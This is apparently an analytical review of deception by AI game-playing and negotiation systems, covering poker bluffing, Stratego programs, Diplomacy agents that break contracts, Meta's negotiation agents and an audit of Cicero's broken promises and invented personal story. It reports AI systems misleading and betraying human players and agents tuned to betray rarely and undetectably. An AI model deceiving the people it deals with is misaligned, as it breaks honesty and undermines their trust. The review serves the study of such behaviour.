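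Wagner and Arkin tried the algorithm on a small wheeled robot with three hiding places and coloured markers along the routes to them. The robot first drove to each place ten times to learn which markers it tended to knock over. To deceive, it set off towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers that would suggest it had gone there, and then turned towards another. The seeker, a second robot that had made its own practice runs, searched the wrong place in 15 of 20 trials.

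That total is weak evidence, because a seeker guessing at random would also be wrong about 13 times in 20. The trial-by-trial results are more convincing. The hider knocked over the wrong markers in seven trials, including all five of its failures. In the other 13, it left the intended trail and the seeker went the wrong way every time. Random guessing would produce 13 wrong choices in a row about once in 200 attempts.

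In a separate simulation, the hider succeeded 78% of the time with no information about the seeker's sensors and 95% of the time when it had information about which of three sensor types the seeker had. Wagner and Arkin had predicted this, since their main claim is that a deceiver needs a model of its target. They also wrote that others might use such techniques for "nefarious purposes" and called for people to discuss possible regulation before the technology developed further.

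Robots have also produced false signals without any such algorithm. Wagner and Arkin describe an earlier experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which robots evolved their own ways of communicating. In colonies of genetically dissimilar robots where selection acted on individuals, some robots evolved to signal that they were near food when they were not.

### Deception in the objective

Developers can also make deception part of a reinforcement-learning agent's objective. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) wanted agents to earn reward while hiding from observers what earned it. In a navigation task, an agent might stay for as long as possible on a route that could lead to several destinations. This is concealment more than false representation, but people who watched the agents identified the true reward less reliably than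 with an honest agent.

One of these methods, the ambiguity model, chooses actions that are consistent with several possible rewards. Lewis and Miller (2023), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains*, found that it didn't work when the agent had no model of its environment and had to learn by trial and error, because the agent explored the wrong places. Their version also behaves deceptively during training, so it gathers experience along the routes it will later use.

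A written objective is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but the agent may still be poor at deceiving. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024) examines an existing algorithm for hiding rewards and finds that it leaks a great deal of information. The algorithm disguises each journey separately, so an observer who compares many journeys can work out the agent's goal.

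### Libratus and Pluribus

Libratus and Pluribus use the kind of randomised strategy that Billings thought might be necessary. Both start from what Brown and Sandholm call a blueprint, a complete strategy computed before the match by self-play using a form of CFR. Texas hold'em is too large to solve in full, so the blueprint covers a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical and allows only certain bet sizes. Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server.

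The blueprint is too coarse for the later stages of a hand, so Libratus, which played against a single opponent, solved a more detailed version of the rest of the hand during play. It repeated this when the opponent made a bet that the simplified game did not include. Overnight, it filled gaps in the blueprint that its opponents' bets had revealed.

Pluribus plays against five opponents, so searching to the end of the hand is usually impractical. It searches a limited distance ahead and assumes that each remaining player will then follow either the blueprint or one of three versions of it, which lean towards folding, calling or raising. Without these alternatives, the search could settle on a plan that works only if the opponents never adjust to it.

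The search also has to consider hands that Pluribus does not hold, since betting only with good hands would reveal them to opponents. Pluribus therefore tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each hand it could hold. It works out how to play all of them, balancing the strategy so that its action reveals little about its hand, before acting on the hand it actually has.

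A simplified two-player example shows how this produces a bluff. Suppose that, given the betting so far, Pluribus is 60% likely to hold a winning hand and 40% likely to hold a losing one, and is considering a bet the size of the pot. By the formula for the bluffing rate, a third of its bets should be bluffs. It can reach that rate by betting every winning hand and three quarters of the losing ones, so that 30 of every 90 bets are bluffs. If it holds a losing hand, it chooses at random whether to bet, with a three in four chance of betting. The bluff comes from a plan for the whole set of hands, and the calculation includes no step for working out how to mislead the opponent about this particular one.

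In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days. It won an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. In its main test, in 2019, Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time. It won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In a second test, five copies of Pluribus played against one professional at a time and won 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15.

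Brown and his colleagues expected their programs to bluff, but had them calculate when to do so. The programs beat professionals, but their win rate doesn't show how much the bluffing contributed.

### Stratego: DeepNash and Ataraxos

Pluribus can plan for every hand it might hold because Texas hold'em has only 1,326 of them. In the board game Stratego, each player arranges 40 pieces whose ranks stay hidden from the opponent until they fight. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so the methods that worked in poker require far too much computation.

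DeepMind's DeepNash, published in 2022, learned Stratego by playing against itself, with its reward adjusted to steer it towards an equilibrium. DeepMind's paper describes several of DeepNash's bluffs. In one, it used a Scout, a weak piece, to chase a valuable enemy piece as though the Scout were the Marshal, the highest-ranking piece in the game. The opponent brought up the Spy, which can capture a Marshal, and lost it to the Scout.

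DeepNash won 42 of 50 games against people on the website Gravon. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that this result is less impressive than it looks. According to the paper, most strong players had left the site by then, and the remaining opponents had no reason to probe for weaknesses because they did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and its losses included games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. The paper promotes a rival program, but the championship result supports its criticism. The strength of the opponents also affects how much DeepNash's bluffs prove, since a bluff that fools an average player may not fool a champion.

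The rival program, Ataraxos, cost less than $8,000 to train, while DeepNash cost an estimated $3 million or more. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses.

Ataraxos learned without human games. One network learned to arrange the pieces and another to move them, and training made both more likely to repeat choices that had led to wins. A third network learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces, which lets the program play out possible continuations before each move. Sokota and colleagues describe no component that models what the opponent believes about Ataraxos's own pieces. A bluff affects the calculation only through the simulated opponent's replies.

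The training also included a reward for unpredictability, which the team reduced gradually. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, but its play became too regular and often easy to exploit. A player whose moves are hard to predict can bluff more easily, though the team was not trying to teach the program to mislead anyone.

Sokota's team writes that Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, requires more bluffing than the standard game. Their program, Ataraxos, beat three of the top four Barrage players. In standard Stratego, players observed that Ataraxos used some bluffs less often than people do but used others that people consider "altogether too risky to play". These observations are impressions rather than counts. The records of all 20 games against Niemeijer are public, so anyone could check them.

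The same techniques produced the strongest program yet for Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score. Misleading a partner only loses points for the team. This suggests that the bluffing in Stratego comes from the game's rewards rather than from anything deceptive in the training method.

### Solly and the rebid

In *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues adapted DeepNash's training method to Liar's Poker. Each player holds a private set of digits and bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined, such as "four 2s". The next player must bid higher or challenge. If all the other players challenge a bid, the bidder can let it stand or replace it once with a higher one (a rebid).

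Their program, Solly, learned a small version of the game in which each player has three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3. In 100 three-player hands against veterans of 1980s and 1990s trading floors, Solly rebid in about 33% of hands, while each human rebid in about 8%. Dewey and colleagues conclude that Solly used the rebid "to bluff more than humans", and note that experienced players would not have considered this good strategy.

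The figures show that Solly rebid more, but a rebid isn't always a bluff. As Dewey and colleagues explain, a player with a strong hand may bid low on one digit to test the other players, then rebid on the digit they hold. A player with a weak hand may rebid to escape a losing bid. Counting bluffs would mean comparing each rebid with the digits Solly held at the time.

It is also unclear whether the extra rebids helped. Solly won 54% of the three-player hands and gained an average of 0.17 units per hand, but the standard error was 0.15, so Solly may have been no better than its opponents.

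Two details of the design affect how much a program like Solly bluffs. During play, the developers set any move probability below 3% to zero, to prevent rare but disastrous choices. This would also remove any bluff that the network had learned to make only occasionally. They also warn that in larger versions of the game, self-play often rewards unreasonably high bids, because the opposing copy bids even higher and loses. Training can therefore reinforce an exaggerated claim that would fail against a good opponent.

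### AlphaStar's feints

The evidence for AlphaStar's feints is thinner than their frequent mention in discussions of AI deception suggests. Park and colleagues, who cite the feints as a case of learned deception, rely on Kelsey Piper's Vox article from January 2019, written after AlphaStar's first matches against professionals. They add that such abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players, but that figure comes from a later version than the one Piper covered, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in October 2019.

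Feints are also harder to identify than bluffs. When a poker player shows a losing hand after a large bet, everyone can see how weak the hand was. In a StarCraft II recording, a feint appears as units approaching a base and turning away, but an abandoned attack would look the same. To tell them apart, a researcher could replay the position many times and check whether AlphaStar still sent the units when the opponent was certain not to respond.

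Even if the feints were real, AlphaStar may not have discovered them. It began by imitating recordings of human games, and human players feint. Reinforcement learning could then have strengthened a trick the program had copied. AlphaStar is therefore a weaker example of learned deception than Ataraxos, which had no human games to copy from.

### Gaps in the builders' accounts

Design papers are most reliable about what the developers wrote into their systems. For example, a reader can find the step in Wagner and Arkin's algorithm that searches for a false signal, and can check that Ataraxos has no such step by reading the code Sokota and colleagues published. The papers are also fairly good evidence of what developers wanted, at least when they state it as plainly as Billings does. But developers can fail to achieve a stated aim, as Meta did when it tried to make Cicero honest.

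Design documents are less reliable on how the finished system behaves. Builders mostly want to show that their program wins, so they describe a bluff when it is striking or when opponents remark on it, and have little reason to count the others. Many also do not say what they would count as deception. Starace and colleagues, who propose risk levels for research on deception, reviewed 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games and found that 39% gave no formal definition of deception.

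Later researchers can't always fill these gaps. When Sokota's team asked to play Ataraxos against DeepNash, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. Unless someone rebuilds the program, researchers can study its bluffs only through the published examples and surviving game records.

A description of a network's layers and training cannot show how the network represents a bluff, because that depends on what it learned. Pluribus's strategy lists how often it would bet each hand, so its developers can read off the bluffing rate directly. Researchers could get something similar from Ataraxos by swapping a Scout for a Marshal in the same position and comparing the move probabilities. That would measure how often Ataraxos bluffs, but not whether anything inside its network corresponds to the mistake the opponent is about to make.

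## Controlled comparisons of programmed, computed and learned deception

A paper on one program playing one game can't show how much of the bluffing is due to the program's origin and how much to the game. Researchers can separate the two by having agents of different origins play the same game and comparing how they deceive. Such experiments are rare, and their agents often differ in more than origin.

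### Two poker programs that trained together

Tarik Začiragić, Aske Plaat and Joost Batenburg made the most direct comparison, in *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*. One of their programs used CFR, the regret-based algorithm behind Libratus and Pluribus. The other was a deep Q-network (DQN), a Q-learning program that uses a neural network to estimate how much reward each available action will eventually bring. It takes the action with the highest estimate and corrects its estimates as it plays.

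Leduc Hold'em is a small poker game that normally uses six cards, but these programs played it with a full 52-card deck. The two players make forced bets of 1 and 2 chips, and each receives one private card. After a round of betting, the dealer turns over a public card, and a second round follows. Raises are 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second. A private card that pairs with the public card beats any unpaired card. Otherwise the higher card wins, with suits breaking ties.

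The programs trained by playing 100,000 games against each other. Before each game, the CFR program worked through the possible lines of play ten times to update its regrets. After each game, the Q-network adjusted its estimates. Once training ended, the researchers logged another 100,000 games.

They counted bluffs in two ways:

- The **threshold detector** counts any raise with an unpaired card below a 10.
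- The **statistical detector** compares the raiser's hand with the other hands that raised in the same situation, and counts it if it is more than half a standard deviation below their average. If pairs made up over 70% of those raises, it counts every unpaired raise. The raise must also pay better than checking or calling.

Under both detectors, a bluff succeeds if the opponent folds immediately.

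| | CFR | Q-network |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffs attempted (both detectors) | More | Fewer |
| Success rate, threshold detector | 36% | 34% |
| Success rate, statistical detector | 37% | 39% |
| Most frequent bluffing cards, threshold detector | 7 to 9 | 4 and 5 |
| Most frequent bluffing cards, statistical detector | 5 to 7 | 5 and 6 |

The programs replied to bluffs in much the same way. Both mostly called before the public card appeared and mostly folded afterwards.

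Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg suggest that CFR bluffs more because it has to stay unpredictable, while the Q-network bluffs only when its estimates favour a bluff. But CFR also favours whichever actions would have earned more, so the two methods differ less than this explanation implies.

### Whether bluffing belongs to the game

The researchers conclude from the similar success rates that bluffing is "an essential aspect of the game, not of the algorithm". Poker theory partly supports this. A bluff succeeds when the opponent folds, and in the simple model of the last betting round, the right folding rate against a bet b into a pot P is b/(P + b), which depends only on those two amounts. For example, the opponent should fold a third of the time against a 4-chip bet into an 8-chip pot. If both programs had learned to defend well, bluffs against them would succeed at similar rates whatever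 algorithm produced the bluffs.

However, an earlier version of the experiment gave a different result. In Začiragić's undergraduate thesis, *Bluffing tendencies in Leduc Hold'em* (2025), the same two algorithms played the six-card game after 10,000 training games. The thesis reports that the Q-network bluffed much more often than CFR, and that CFR folded to fewer than 2,000 of the Q-network's bluffs, called over 12,000 and raised over 5,000.

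These figures are inconsistent. The thesis reports about 44,000 bluffs by the Q-network but only about 19,000 replies by CFR, although every bluff gets a reply. It also reports more than 40,000 replies by the Q-network, which supposedly faced fewer bluffs. Some of the charts may have the two programs' names swapped, in which case CFR may have bluffed more often in both experiments. Either way, one program's bluffs worked about a third of the time and the other's about a tenth, so the close match in success rates did not appear in the smaller game.

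The detectors are another problem because they infer misrepresentation from the strength of the hand. Before the public card appears, a 9 is ahead of at least 28 of the 51 cards the opponent could hold. Raising with it is an ordinary bet on a hand that is probably winning, but the threshold detector counts it as a bluff. If a program raised regardless of its card, the detector would count 62% of its first-round raises as bluffs, because eight of the thirteen ranks are below 10.

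This matters most for the CFR program, whose supposed bluffs became more frequent as its card improved from a 2 to a 9. In von Neumann's poker model, bluffs come from the worst hands. One would expect this increase if many of CFR's "bluffs" were normal raises with decent cards. The statistical detector is stricter, but it would flag weak-looking raises even in a program that raised only with good hands, since some of those hands would still be well below the average.

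It is also doubtful that this CFR program computed its bluffs from an equilibrium. CFR's guarantee of approaching equilibrium depends on reducing both players' regret, but this program took the Q-network's current behaviour as given and adjusted to it, so its bluffs were partly learned from one opponent. Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg acknowledge that they trained too briefly to guarantee equilibrium play, although their conclusion describes CFR as computing the equilibrium.

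The two programs also adapted to each other. If the Q-network folded too often, CFR would learn to bluff more, and the Q-network would then learn to call. Similar folding rates could result from this. The researchers instead take them as a sign of similar skill, but Začiragić had chosen the Q-network's settings for the thesis partly because they brought its win rate closest to CFR's. The later paper lists the same network size, learning rate and batch size.

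Another reason to think the algorithm matters is that a Q-network always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so with a given card and betting history it either always bluffs or never does. Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker requires the second player to bluff with exactly a third of Jacks, which such a program cannot do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), Heinrich and Silver found that a deep Q-network did not approach an equilibrium in six-card Leduc Hold'em, but their own method, which learns an average of the program's past strategies, did.

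This limitation may matter less with 52 cards. A program can get close to the right overall bluffing rate by always bluffing with some ranks and never with others, much as the bettor does in von Neumann's model. The size of the deck could therefore affect a Q-network's bluffing more than CFR's.

Bluffing seems to belong to the game in the sense that the game mainly determines whether a competent program will bluff at all, as the theory of poker already suggested. But how often the program bluffs, and with which hands, also depends on the algorithm, the training and the opponent. The programs in the Leduc experiment differed in both how often they bluffed and which hands they bluffed with.

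A better test would train several copies of each program through self-play, then have them all play the same outside opponents and compare their bluffing with an exact solution of the game. Several copies are needed because 100,000 games between one trained pair give precise results for that pair only. Rudolph and colleagues repeated training runs with identical settings but different random starting points, and one method found an equilibrium in only some of them.

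### Programmed and learned betrayal in Diplomacy

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) controlled for skill more carefully in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*. All their agents used the same fixed neural networks to propose and evaluate moves. The networks had learned from human games and then from reward. The agents differed only in how they communicated and handled agreements.

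The agents could not talk, but pairs of them made formal contracts about the coming turn. In one version, the only possible contract was a promise of peace, while in the other, a contract specified both sides' exact moves. Agents that always kept their contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not make any.

The researchers then wrote two agents that could break their contracts:

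- The **Simple Deviator** chooses its moves as though it had never made an agreement.
- The **Conditional Deviator** assumes that its partner will keep the agreement. It estimates the value of its best move that keeps the contract and of its best move that breaks it, and plays whichever is worth more.

Even the Simple Deviator clearly outperformed the agents that kept their word. The Conditional Deviator won two to three times as often as they did.

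Both agents negotiate exactly as an honest agent would, then choose moves that may break the agreement. Their partners systematically expect moves that the agents don't make, which meets the behavioural definition of deception. But during negotiation, each agent evaluates a contract as though it will keep it. By Ward's test, it arguably believes its promise at that point, so it would not be deceiving. Programmed deception can therefore be less deliberate than the term implies.

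Kramár's team also wrote two kinds of agent that respond to broken contracts. Binary Negotiators refuse any further deals with an agent that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the offender lose, by choosing moves that maximise their own estimated chance of winning minus the offender's.

Refusing further deals with a Conditional Deviator greatly reduced its advantage and sometimes reversed it. Active punishment worked better, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, they won much more often than the deviators did. A deviator that broke contracts for even a small gain made enemies early in the game.

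The Learned Deviator keeps its agreements until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking a contract is above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate is below another. From then on, it behaves like the Conditional Deviator. The researchers tried a grid of threshold pairs, playing over 40,000 games with each pair against six Sanctioning Agents, and kept the pair that won most often.

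| | Peace contracts | Exact-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of first betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Extra wins compared with Sanctioning Agents | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The Learned Deviator won slightly more than half of the few games in which it broke a contract, even though each game had seven players. Betrayal may not have caused most of those wins, because the thresholds favour breaking a contract when its opponents are already weak.

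These results do not show that learned deception is milder than programmed deception. The hand-written agents won two to three times as often against partners that never punished them, while the Learned Deviator gained its small advantage against six partners that did. If its thresholds let it break a contract at the first profitable opportunity, the Learned Deviator becomes a Conditional Deviator. A search for the best thresholds against trusting partners could have settled on those values and so produced frequent betrayal.

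Against agents that punish betrayal, learning made it rarer, more profitable and harder to notice. Someone who checked 100 of the Learned Deviator's peace contracts at random would have only about an 18% chance of finding a broken one.

Only part of this agent was learned. It learned two numbers that determine when it starts breaking contracts. The researchers wrote the procedure for breaking them and chose the two features of the game it considers.

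The agent resembles human players, who sometimes keep their promises until a decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues find the similarity striking and suggest that Diplomacy rewards this strategy whoever is playing. They may be right, but they had already told the agent to look for a large gain and a weak response, so it had little room to discover a different strategy.

An agent that uses its moves to punish an offender also hurts its own chances, and the harm is greater when many agents break contracts. The researchers found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not fully stable. If the agents kept learning, some might stop punishing or start breaking contracts themselves.

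### Feigned interest in worthless items

Meta's negotiation agents are a common example of unintended deception. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats et al., 2017) compared agents trained only to imitate people with agents that also pursued a score.

Two negotiators exchanged messages in English to divide a set of five to seven items, made up of books, hats and balls. Each item had a different value for each negotiator, and neither could see the other's values. The whole set was worth 10 points to each of them, and they earned nothing if they failed to agree.

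The researchers collected 5,808 human negotiations and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then used two methods to make the agent pursue its own score. The first was reward training, in which the agent practised against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The second was planning during the conversation, in which the agent generated ten possible messages, simulated five continuations of the negotiation for each, and sent the message with the highest expected score.

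When they negotiated with people, the four versions performed as follows. The scores count a failed negotiation as 0.

| Version | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods scored 8.3 against the imitation agent, which scored 4.2. Against people, it scored no better than the imitation agent did, because people often preferred no deal to giving in. During training, hard bargaining had rarely ended without a deal, so the agent had little chance to learn that risk.

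The evidence for deception is a short passage in which Lewis and colleagues report "numerous cases" of feigned interest followed by a concession. They do not say how many cases they found, how often each version did this, or whether the imitation agent and the human negotiators did it too.

One published example comes from the version with both reward training and planning. Two hats were worth 5 points each to the agent, while the four books and the ball were worth nothing to it. It first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and gave up the rest. It earned all 10 points and the person earned 6.

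The opening demand could mislead someone into thinking that the agent wanted the books, but an agent that simply asks for as much as possible would behave the same way. The researchers report that their score-driven agents bargained aggressively and tended to repeat demands. The person made the only false statement in the conversation, saying the ball was worth nothing to them when it was worth 2 points.

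The example also doesn't show where the tactic came from. Lewis's team say that people in the data were generally honest, so the imitation model would give a deceptive message a low probability. They point out that planning could still select such a message if it led to a high score. An agent could therefore feign interest through planning, without any reward training. In that case "learned deception" would be the wrong label, because the agent would compute the tactic during the conversation.

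The version with both methods had another misleading habit. It sometimes began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which frustrated the people it was negotiating with. In the human data, messages that begin this way usually come at the end of a negotiation, and the researchers suggest that the agent had learned to expect acceptance after such words. If so, it was using words of agreement to get agreement, which didn't require any idea of what the other person believed.

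The code and the human negotiations are public, so other researchers could count how often each of the four versions asks for items that are worthless to it and later gives them up. They could also tell an agent in advance which items its partner values. An agent that feigns interest strategically should ask for worthless items mainly when its partner wants them, because it gains nothing by conceding items its partner doesn't want, while a merely greedy agent should ask for them either way.

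## Game transcripts: what Cicero said and did in Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta tried to build a program, Cicero, that could negotiate with people in English and win at Diplomacy while staying mostly honest. Nobody had tried to stop Meta's 2017 negotiation agents from pretending to want items they did not need. Records of Cicero's games let outsiders compare its promises with its moves.

Diplomacy is played on a map of Europe with 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. Each turn, the seven players talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Equal forces block each other, but one player's units can support another's attack or defence. Players therefore make little progress alone and need allies, but no rule requires them to keep their agreements.

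### How Cicero planned and talked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a planning component that chose Cicero's moves and a language model that wrote its messages. An "intent" linked the two by listing the moves planned for Cicero and the moves to discuss with the message's recipient.

The planner learned to judge positions through self-play reinforcement learning, in games without conversation. Earlier programs trained only by self-play had developed ways of playing that human allies found hard to work with, so Meta penalised play that differed too much from that of humans.

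The language model learned by imitating 12.9 million messages from 40,408 human games. To make it follow an intent, the researchers had to label each training message with the moves it implied. The moves players actually made would have been poor labels because players lie. If England promised to support France and then attacked, labelling the promise with the attack would teach the model to write friendly promises when planning attacks.

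Meta trained a separate labelling model to infer which moves a message implied. It trained this model on a "truthful" subset of the games, which left out the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive. A turn looked deceptive if the next one was likely to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn".

Only Cicero's labelling model was limited to the truthful subset of messages, although Park and colleagues write that Meta trained Cicero on that subset. The language model that talked to people learned from the full set, including the lies. The labels taught this model to match its words to a plan but did not remove the lies.

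During a game, Cicero repeated the following steps:

1. **Predict the other players.** It estimated each player's moves from the board and their conversation, assuming that people partly follow human habits and partly do what benefits them.
2. **Choose a move.** It picked the move with the best expected result against those predictions, with a small preference for moves that fitted what it had said.
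3. **Set the intent.** It combined this move with a likely move by the other player, choosing the one that would help Cicero most. A model of human play filled in both players' moves for later turns.
4. **Write and filter messages.** The language model wrote messages to fit the intent, and a series of filters rejected bad ones.
5. **Update the plan.** Cicero recomputed its intent whenever it sent or received a message. At the end of the turn, it played the most recent one.

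Two of the filters affected honesty. The first rejected messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. In a test of 1,013 messages from an early version, 20 contradicted the plan. The filter caught 65% of these and rejected 24% of the others. At those rates, just under 1% of the messages that passed would contradict Cicero's plan, or about one per game.

The second filter was meant to stop Cicero from giving away its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where a player should not announce "rock". For each candidate message, the program predicted how the recipient would respond and how well Cicero's planned move would then turn out. When eight candidates differed enough in value, it discarded the worst three. The researchers set the threshold so this would happen about 15% of the time.

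### Results and claims of honesty

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

Meta did not tell the players that they were facing a program until the study was over. It wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and it expected people to treat a known program differently. So whether or not Cicero was honest about its moves, its opponents began with the false belief that it was human, and Meta had chosen not to correct them.

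The developers credited Cicero's success partly to honesty. Bakhtin and colleagues write that they controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, said that Cicero played better when it didn't lie and that it usually answered honestly when asked about its plans. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some messages contradicted Cicero's plans, but they do not report how often it broke its promises.

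### What the audit found

Park and colleagues searched the game records for deception and found examples that Meta's paper had not reported. In the best-known example, Cicero, playing France, promised to help England against an invasion of the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany, its partner in the planned invasion, that they were ready to attack and that England thought it had French support.

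In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone between them free of troops, but soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. In another game, playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, it said it had expected Russia to betray it first.

The invented phone call with a girlfriend, unlike Cicero's other falsehoods, wasn't about moves or alliances. Park and colleagues suggest that it may have increased the other player's trust by making Cicero seem human.

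These examples show that, despite Meta's efforts, Cicero sometimes told people things that were false or did not do what it said it would. But Park and colleagues chose the examples because they were deceptive, and do not report how many messages they read or how many broken promises they found, so the examples do not show how often Cicero misled people. Measuring that would require a random sample of messages and, ideally, a comparison with the human players in the same games.

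The audit is also weak evidence about whether deception helped Cicero win. Cicero finished the North Sea game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues say its repeated deception helped it win. It may have, but Cicero was also a very strong tactical player, and we can't separate the two effects from one game.

### The claim that Cicero changed its mind

According to *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, Mike Lewis, who helped create Cicero at Meta, wrote before the audit appeared that Cicero's messages always match "actions it currently plans to take", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". By then, the team had also said, while answering questions online as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero might not follow through on a discussion but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents.

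Park and colleagues reject a change of plan as the explanation for the North Sea promise because Cicero reassured England after agreeing with Germany to attack. This timing seems decisive at first, since few people would believe that a person who did the same had changed their mind.

But Cicero could change its plan after any message. It could have planned an attack with Germany, switched to a plan to help England when it wrote to England, and then switched back. The setup for these fast games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn, makes this more plausible. A separate machine handled each conversation and restarted its work only when its own partner sent a message. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that messages could therefore lag slightly behind other conversations. The plan behind the message to England may not have reflected the latest exchange with Germany.

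Cicero could also have misled England without changing its plan. An intent included only the moves of Cicero and the player it was addressing, so an intent for a message to England could not include a German invasion. The filter for contradictions checked only Cicero's own move in the current turn, so an offer to help England if someone invaded might pass even while Cicero was encouraging Germany to invade. Lewis's statement about Cicero's messages could then be true even though England was deceived.

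A third possibility is that the message did contradict Cicero's plan and the filter missed it. Readers can't tell from the transcript which explanation is right, because it shows the messages but not the intents behind them. Meta released Cicero's code, so researchers could recreate the position and the conversations, run the program many times, and record its intent each time it reassured England. If it usually planned to act against England while promising help, the claim that it later changed its plan would not hold for this example.

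If Cicero changed its plans after making a promise, the promise was not intentionally deceptive, but it could still mislead an ally, because people expect a promise to hold until they hear otherwise. The component that determined when Cicero sent messages had no access to its intents, so a decision to betray an ally could not by itself trigger a warning. The ally might learn of the change only when the orders were revealed.

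Cicero's promises about later turns had even less basis in its planning, because the planner chose only the current turn's move. The future moves in an intent came from a model that imitated people. If Cicero told an ally what it would do next year, it was describing what a human player might plan to do. It had not chosen that move and was not committed to making it.

Cicero's broken promises therefore fit the behavioural definition of deception if they formed a regular pattern. They meet Ward's stricter definition only if Cicero did not believe the promises when it made them. For most of them, the public record does not show whether it did.

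### Where the deception came from

Park and colleagues call Cicero "an expert liar" and present it as a system that learned to deceive, but its training never rewarded it for lying. The language model learned only to imitate human messages, and the self-play training contained no conversation.

Reward could still affect what Cicero said and did, because the reward-trained planner chose the moves that its messages had to fit. The planner also decided whether to keep an agreement. It chose the move a with the highest value of

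u(a) + 0.003 × ln τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected final score, from 0 to 1, and τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make move a after the same conversation. Because people often keep their agreements, the second term favors moves that keep Cicero's agreements.

That reason is weak. Suppose Cicero has promised not to attack, and its model of human play gives a 99% chance of keeping the promise and a 1% chance of attacking. The second term then favours keeping the promise by 0.003 × ln 99, or about 0.014. Cicero attacks if doing so would raise its expected score by more than that. An average player's score is 1/7, or about 0.143, so Cicero would break the promise for a gain of a tenth of an average score.

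This is the most likely explanation for the attack on Russia and the broken agreement with England. The language model made a promise that matched the plan at the time, and the planner abandoned it when another move looked better. Training for reward taught Cicero which moves were valuable, but the developers decided how little weight to give past promises. MetaAI_Official wrote in another answer that Cicero "always tries to maximize its own score", though there was also a penalty for departing from human-like play.

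The phone call is a much clearer case of imitation. Bakhtin and colleagues report that the language model tended to invent details about its personal life because human players often discuss theirs. They blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "internet", to reduce this. The filters didn't catch the girlfriend story. It may have helped Cicero seem human, but nothing in its training suggests that this was why it told the story.

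Cicero's explanation to Russia probably has a similar origin. The planner predicted other players' moves, so Cicero may really have expected a betrayal. But the language model had no record of why the planner had chosen the attack, and the developers found that it was poor at explaining its moves. A human player who had just attacked an ally might well give the same excuse, and that would be enough for the model to produce it.

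Imitation may also have contributed to the North Sea promise. Bakhtin and colleagues note that people rarely admit to hostile plans, so the model had few examples of players writing honestly to someone they were about to attack. The model's input also included Cicero's conversations with all six other players. Cicero's remark to Germany about England's false belief shows that the model could write like a human schemer, but it doesn't show that the planner had relied on that belief.

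At least some of Cicero's withholding of information was programmed, because Meta added a filter to remove messages that gave too much away. Goff told Vice that Cicero learned on its own not to volunteer information. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* similarly gives Cicero as an example of strategic hiding that emerged without an explicit model of the opponent, although Cicero did model its opponents.

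The filter also comes closer to Ward's test for intention than the language model does. It kept or discarded messages because of their predicted effect on the recipient's moves. If the recipient were certain to make the same moves whatever Cicero said, the messages would have equal value and the filter would have no basis for discarding any. Together with the check for contradictions, it favoured messages that neither denied Cicero's plan nor revealed it. Such a message can mislead without containing a false statement.

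Classifying Cicero among the imitated systems therefore fits the phone call best and the broken agreements least. Many of those agreements probably failed because the planner could revise Cicero's intentions after each message, while the human players took its stated intentions as promises. This could happen without either the planner or the dialogue model learning to lie.

### How often Cicero broke its word

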